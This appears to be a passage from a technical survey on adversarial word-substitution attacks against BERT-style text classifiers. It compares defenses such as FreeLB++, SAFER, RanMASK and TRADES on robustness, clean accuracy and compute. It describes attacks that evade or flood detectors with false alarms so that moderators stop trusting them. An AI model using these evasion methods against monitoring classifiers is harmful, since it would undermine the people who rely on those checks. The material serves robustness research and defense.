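An attacker may also want a detector to raise false alarms. Moderators who see many of them may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. Rusert altered texts so that the detector reported an attack but the classifier still labeled them correctly. On AG News, FGWS wrongly flagged about 17% of unaltered texts, averaged over three classifiers, and about 65% of the altered ones. Across all four datasets, detection accuracy fell by an average of 39 points for WDR and 62 for FGWS.

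Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier is confident. With a cutoff of about 90%, FGWS's accuracy on these texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on texts altered by PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. This rule would help the patient attacker from the RDE experiment, because the detector would never flag a text that fools the classifier with more than 90% confidence.

### Why detection scores need a table of their own

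A detector's true positive rate (TPR) of 90% can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy under attack of 50%. The TPR usually covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. It also doesn't include false alarms, and flagging a text doesn't recover its correct label.

Take the earlier classifier that labels 940 of 1,000 texts correctly until an attacker flips 700 of them. Add a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and suppose it flags failed attacks no more often than unaltered texts:

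| Outcome | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with the correct label | 846 | 216 |
| Flagged | 100 | 660 |
| Accepted with the wrong label | 54 | 124 |

If a flagged text counts as a failure, accuracy under attack is 21.6%, slightly worse than the 24% without a detector. If it counts as a success, accuracy is 87.6%, but a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score under this rule.

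A joint measure would have to include all three outcomes, for attacked and unaltered texts, at a threshold chosen in advance. The attacker would have to face the same limits as in tests of other defenses, and an attack should count as successful only if the text gets a wrong label and passes the detector. The evaluator could then weight false alarms by how much harm they do in a given service.

Detectors that repair texts come closer to this, because every text ends up with a label. Wang and colleagues report that BERT with RS&V labeled 92.5% of AG News texts correctly under TextFooler. But the attacks didn't take the detector into account, and they reduced undefended BERT's accuracy only to 61.3%, compared with 19.1% in the 2021 benchmark. The 92.5% therefore isn't comparable to FreeLB++'s 51.5%. The two defenses could be compared directly if TextFooler attacked the combined scores of RS&V's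 25 copies under the 2021 limits, as it did with SAFER.

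## What did robustness cost in clean accuracy and computation?

In the 2021 benchmark, several defenses made BERT more accurate on unaltered texts as well as harder to attack. Others lowered its clean accuracy, by as much as 4.3 points. From the results of Li and colleagues, the changes from undefended BERT, in percentage points, were:

| Defense | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
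|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | −0.1 | +19.5 | −0.2 | +8.7 |
| MixADA | −0.2 | +18.4 | −0.2 | +8.7 |
| PGD-K | +0.2 | +5.7 | +1.1 | +15.7 |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +12.5 | +0.9 | +19.1 |
| TA-VAT | +0.3 | +11.9 | +0.9 | +17.9 |
| InfoBERT | +0.6 | +12.7 | −0.1 | +8.9 |
| DNE | −0.6 | +9.6 | −1.7 | +17.7 |
| ASCC | −2.2 | +9.1 | −4.3 | +9.1 |
| SAFER | −0.2 | +12.7 | −0.6 | +29.2 |
| RanMASK | −2.8 | +18.8 | +0.2 | +11.7 |
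| FreeLB++ | +0.6 | +32.4 | +1.1 | +35.0 |

A larger loss of clean accuracy did not bring more robustness. On IMDB, ASCC lost the most clean accuracy but gained less than a third as much robustness against TextFooler as SAFER, which lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy was measured on the full test sets, so FreeLB++'s gains amount to about 46 more correct classifications out of 7,600 on AG News and 275 out of 25,000 on IMDB. If the models with and without FreeLB++ differed in correctness on 3% of the AG News items, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points. The AG News gain of about 0.6 points is only slightly larger than that and could change with retraining, while the IMDB gain of about 1.1 points is more convincing.

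RanMASK's small gain on IMDB is probably not real. The attack success rates against it imply that it labeled only about 86.5% of the reviews correctly before the attack. *CERT-ED* (2024), which introduces another smoothing defense, reports 86.9% for RanMASK on IMDB with 90% masking. The benchmark may therefore have attacked a heavily masked model but listed the clean accuracy of a lightly masked one. In that case, RanMASK lost five to six points of clean accuracy, and light masking would not explain its weak result on IMDB.

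### Why some defenses raise clean accuracy

A large model can learn accidental patterns in its training texts. If the few training reviews that mention Prague all happen to be positive, the model may treat "Prague" as praise. Embedding-space training shifts the vectors that most affect the answer, so a model that relies on a single word does badly during training and has to use more of the text. Discouraging a model from fitting accidental patterns is called regularization, and Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB for this purpose.

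FreeLB++'s clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while its accuracy under attack kept rising until 30. Increasing the number of steps within that range therefore trades some clean accuracy for robustness.

Heavy masking lowers clean accuracy because it hides words that the classifier needs. Hull training lowers it because the model learns to ignore differences between listed words, some of which matter. Using the attacker's synonym list instead of their own made SAFER, DNE and ASCC more robust on AG News, but lowered their clean accuracy by another 0.5 to 0.9 points.

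Masking reduces clean accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. *CERT-ED* reports that RanMASK's clean accuracy on IMDB was 90.2% with 80% masking, 86.9% with 90%, and 50.0% with 95%, which is no better than guessing between IMDB's two labels. On LUN, a set of news texts averaging 270 words, the same masking rates gave 98.7%, 97.9% and 95.6%, compared with 99.2% without a defense.

*CERT-ED* deletes random words instead of masking them. With 95% of the words deleted, it still labeled 85.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Its median certificate covered three edits, while RanMASK's never covered more than two.

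Comparing whole curves can also change which defense looks better. *MaskPure* describes its method as more efficient than RanMASK because it reaches its largest certificate at a lower masking rate. But among settings with a median certificate of two words on AG News, RanMASK's best clean accuracy is 95.7% and MaskPure's is 94.0%. For a given guarantee, the masking rate matters to a defender only because it affects accuracy and computation.

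### Setting the balance explicitly

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A classifier's robust error is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered texts that it mislabels, and boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an attacker can cause it to mislabel by altering them. If a classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 unaltered texts and an attacker can cause it to mislabel 700 more, its robust error is 6% + 70% = 76%.

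Reducing one part can increase the other. In their example, inputs lie on a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating correct labels, and the attacker can move any input by the width of one stripe. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but the attacker can flip every answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere is wrong half the time, but the attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is 50%.

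Synonym lists can create a similar conflict, since chains of synonyms can connect "good" to "bad".

The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, TRADES, uses the objective

min_f E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(x′) L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ ranges over the inputs an attacker may use. The first term rewards correct answers on the original. The second penalizes any difference between the answers on the original and the altered input, and 1/λ sets its weight. ASCC's objective has the same structure, with β in place of 1/λ, although Dong and colleagues fixed β at 4.

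Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten values of 1/λ. On CIFAR, the set of small images, the results included:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increases in the weight add a lot of robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the weight across its full range added 4.6 points of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because MNIST is an easier task.

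### Training on TextGrad's attacks

Hou and colleagues found a much higher price on SST-2, the set of short film reviews. They trained BERT on texts altered by TextGrad, their gradient-based attack, and tried both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. They also trained a model on TextFooler's attacks:

| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
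| FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| TextFooler's attacks | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad's attacks | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| TextGrad's attacks, with TRADES | 81.5% | 55.9% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 39.4% |

Training on TextGrad's attacks raised accuracy under TextGrad by 44.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12.7. TRADES did slightly better on both measures.

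Each kind of training works best against the attack it used. Under TextFooler, the model trained on TextFooler's attacks leads the TRADES model by 14 points and also has higher clean accuracy. The TRADES model, which was trained on TextGrad's attacks, leads under BERT-Attack and BAE, but both take their substitutes from a masked language model, as TextGrad does.

The model trained on TextFooler's attacks scored 54.9% on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of attacked texts, and the two trained on TextGrad's scored 53.5% and 51.4%. Hou and colleagues point out that the collection was produced partly with TextFooler. So none of these tests clearly shows which model would do best against an unrelated attack.

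Wrong training labels may account for part of the lost clean accuracy. When people labeled a sample of TextGrad's successful attacks, they chose the original label for fewer than half. If the training texts were similar, the model was often trained to label a review positive after the attack had made it negative. The same problem inflates the gain in robustness, because a model that keeps the old label for such a review counts as robust.

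Clean accuracy also kept falling as training continued, even though accuracy under attack leveled off within two epochs, or passes through the training data. Stopping early would have preserved some clean accuracy.

### Does a free gain mean the test was weak?

Robustness gains that leave clean accuracy unchanged are suspect, because a defense that only interferes with the attack can leave the classifier's labels for ordinary texts as they were. The clearest example is the temperature experiment by Raina and colleagues, which tripled accuracy under TextFooler without changing any labels. FreeLB also fits this pattern on SST-2, where it did not reduce clean accuracy but lost most of its advantage under TextGrad.

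A classifier can, however, be robust without being less accurate. The two goals conflict in the stripes example because inputs with different labels are close enough for the attacker to change one into the other. When such inputs are further apart, as they mostly seem to be on MNIST, one classifier can be both accurate and robust. AG News may be closer to that case than SST-2, because a news item usually contains many words about its topic. Even on SST-2, PGD kept a modest gain of 4.1 points under TextGrad, a strong attack, while losing only 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

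A defense that loses more clean accuracy isn't necessarily more robust. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud compared interval bound propagation (IBP) with ATFL, which trains on attacked texts that it generates quickly with gradients. With a BiLSTM on Yahoo! Answers, IBP lowered clean accuracy by 20.4 points and ATFL by 1.1. Under the PWWS attack, accuracy was 47.3% with IBP and 61.7% with ATFL. However, IBP can provide a proof of robustness, which ATFL doesn't.

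The TextGrad results don't establish whether FreeLB++ improved robustness in the 2021 benchmark without reducing clean accuracy, because Hou and colleagues used shorter texts, a different limit on changed words and a FreeLB model trained with far fewer steps. Attacking FreeLB++ with TextGrad on AG News and IMDB, under the benchmark's limits, would be a decisive test. If most of the 32-point gain remained, FreeLB++ would be a real exception to the trade-off.

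### The cost of training

Ordinary training computes the loss and its gradients once for each batch of texts. FreeLB computes them K times for K steps, and PGD-K computes them K + 1 times. Li and colleagues appear to have used FreeLB++ with 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so it would need about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training on AG News and about 10 times as much on IMDB. FreeLB is called "free" because it needs no more computation than PGD. Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial training is typically more than 10 times slower than ordinary training.

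The extra steps can be worth the computation, because FreeLB++ stood out from the other defenses on IMDB only when Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained it with at least 30 steps.

With this many steps, shifting vectors may no longer be cheaper than attacking the training texts. Suppose that computing gradients takes twice as long as classifying a text, so that each training step costs as much as three classifications. Over ten epochs, the number Hou and colleagues used for their defended models, FreeLB++ with 30 steps would cost

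30 × 3 × 120,000 × 10 = 108 million classifications

on AG News. Attacking every training item once with TextFooler takes about 38 million queries, and training on the enlarged dataset adds about 7 million. However, a greedy attack makes many of its queries one after another and also has to run a sentence encoder, so it may still take longer in practice.

Few papers report measured running times. On SST-2, Hou and colleagues report average attack times per text of 1.03 seconds for TextFooler, 3.65 for TextGrad, 9.41 for the Bayesian search and 11.44 for GBDA. At those rates, attacking 10,000 training reviews once would take about three hours with TextFooler and ten with TextGrad. For training, Hou and colleagues cut TextGrad from 20 steps to 5 and from ten restarts to one, which should make it much faster.

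For smaller networks, training time depends heavily on the architecture. On IMDB, GBM had a large advantage over IBP in training time only with the BiLSTM. With a CNN, an epoch took 2 seconds with GBM and 5 seconds with IBP.

### The cost of each answer

FreeLB++ and ASCC classify a new text once, as undefended BERT does. In the benchmark, SAFER, RanMASK and DNE classify 100 copies of each AG News item and 16 of each IMDB review. For texts of average length, that is about 4,400 words per news item and 3,300 per review. A service can process the copies in parallel to keep the delay short, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

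Which defense needs less computation therefore depends on how many texts the service handles. Under the same assumptions, training FreeLB++ takes more computation than training ordinary BERT, by the equivalent of about 104 million classifications. Smoothing needs 99 extra classifications for each news item. After about a million items, FreeLB++ needs less computation in total, if the smoothing defense takes no more computation to train than ordinary BERT. A busy spam filter would soon reach that number, but a small archive might never reach it.

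Classifying multiple copies of each text also increases the computation needed to test the defenses. TextFooler submitted an average of 1,702 texts per IMDB review against SAFER, which classified 16 copies of each, for a total of about 27,000 classifications per review. The attack needed about 1,000 classifications per review against FreeLB++. With 100 copies, SAFER's total would have been about 170,000.

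Certifying a prediction requires far more copies of the text than making an ordinary prediction. SAFER and RanMASK used 5,000 per text, and Text-CRS used 100,000. Deleting words, as *CERT-ED* does, should reduce the computation needed for each copy. With 90% of the words deleted, an average IMDB review shrinks from about 231 words to 23, whereas RanMASK's copies keep their full length because a blank replaces each hidden word.
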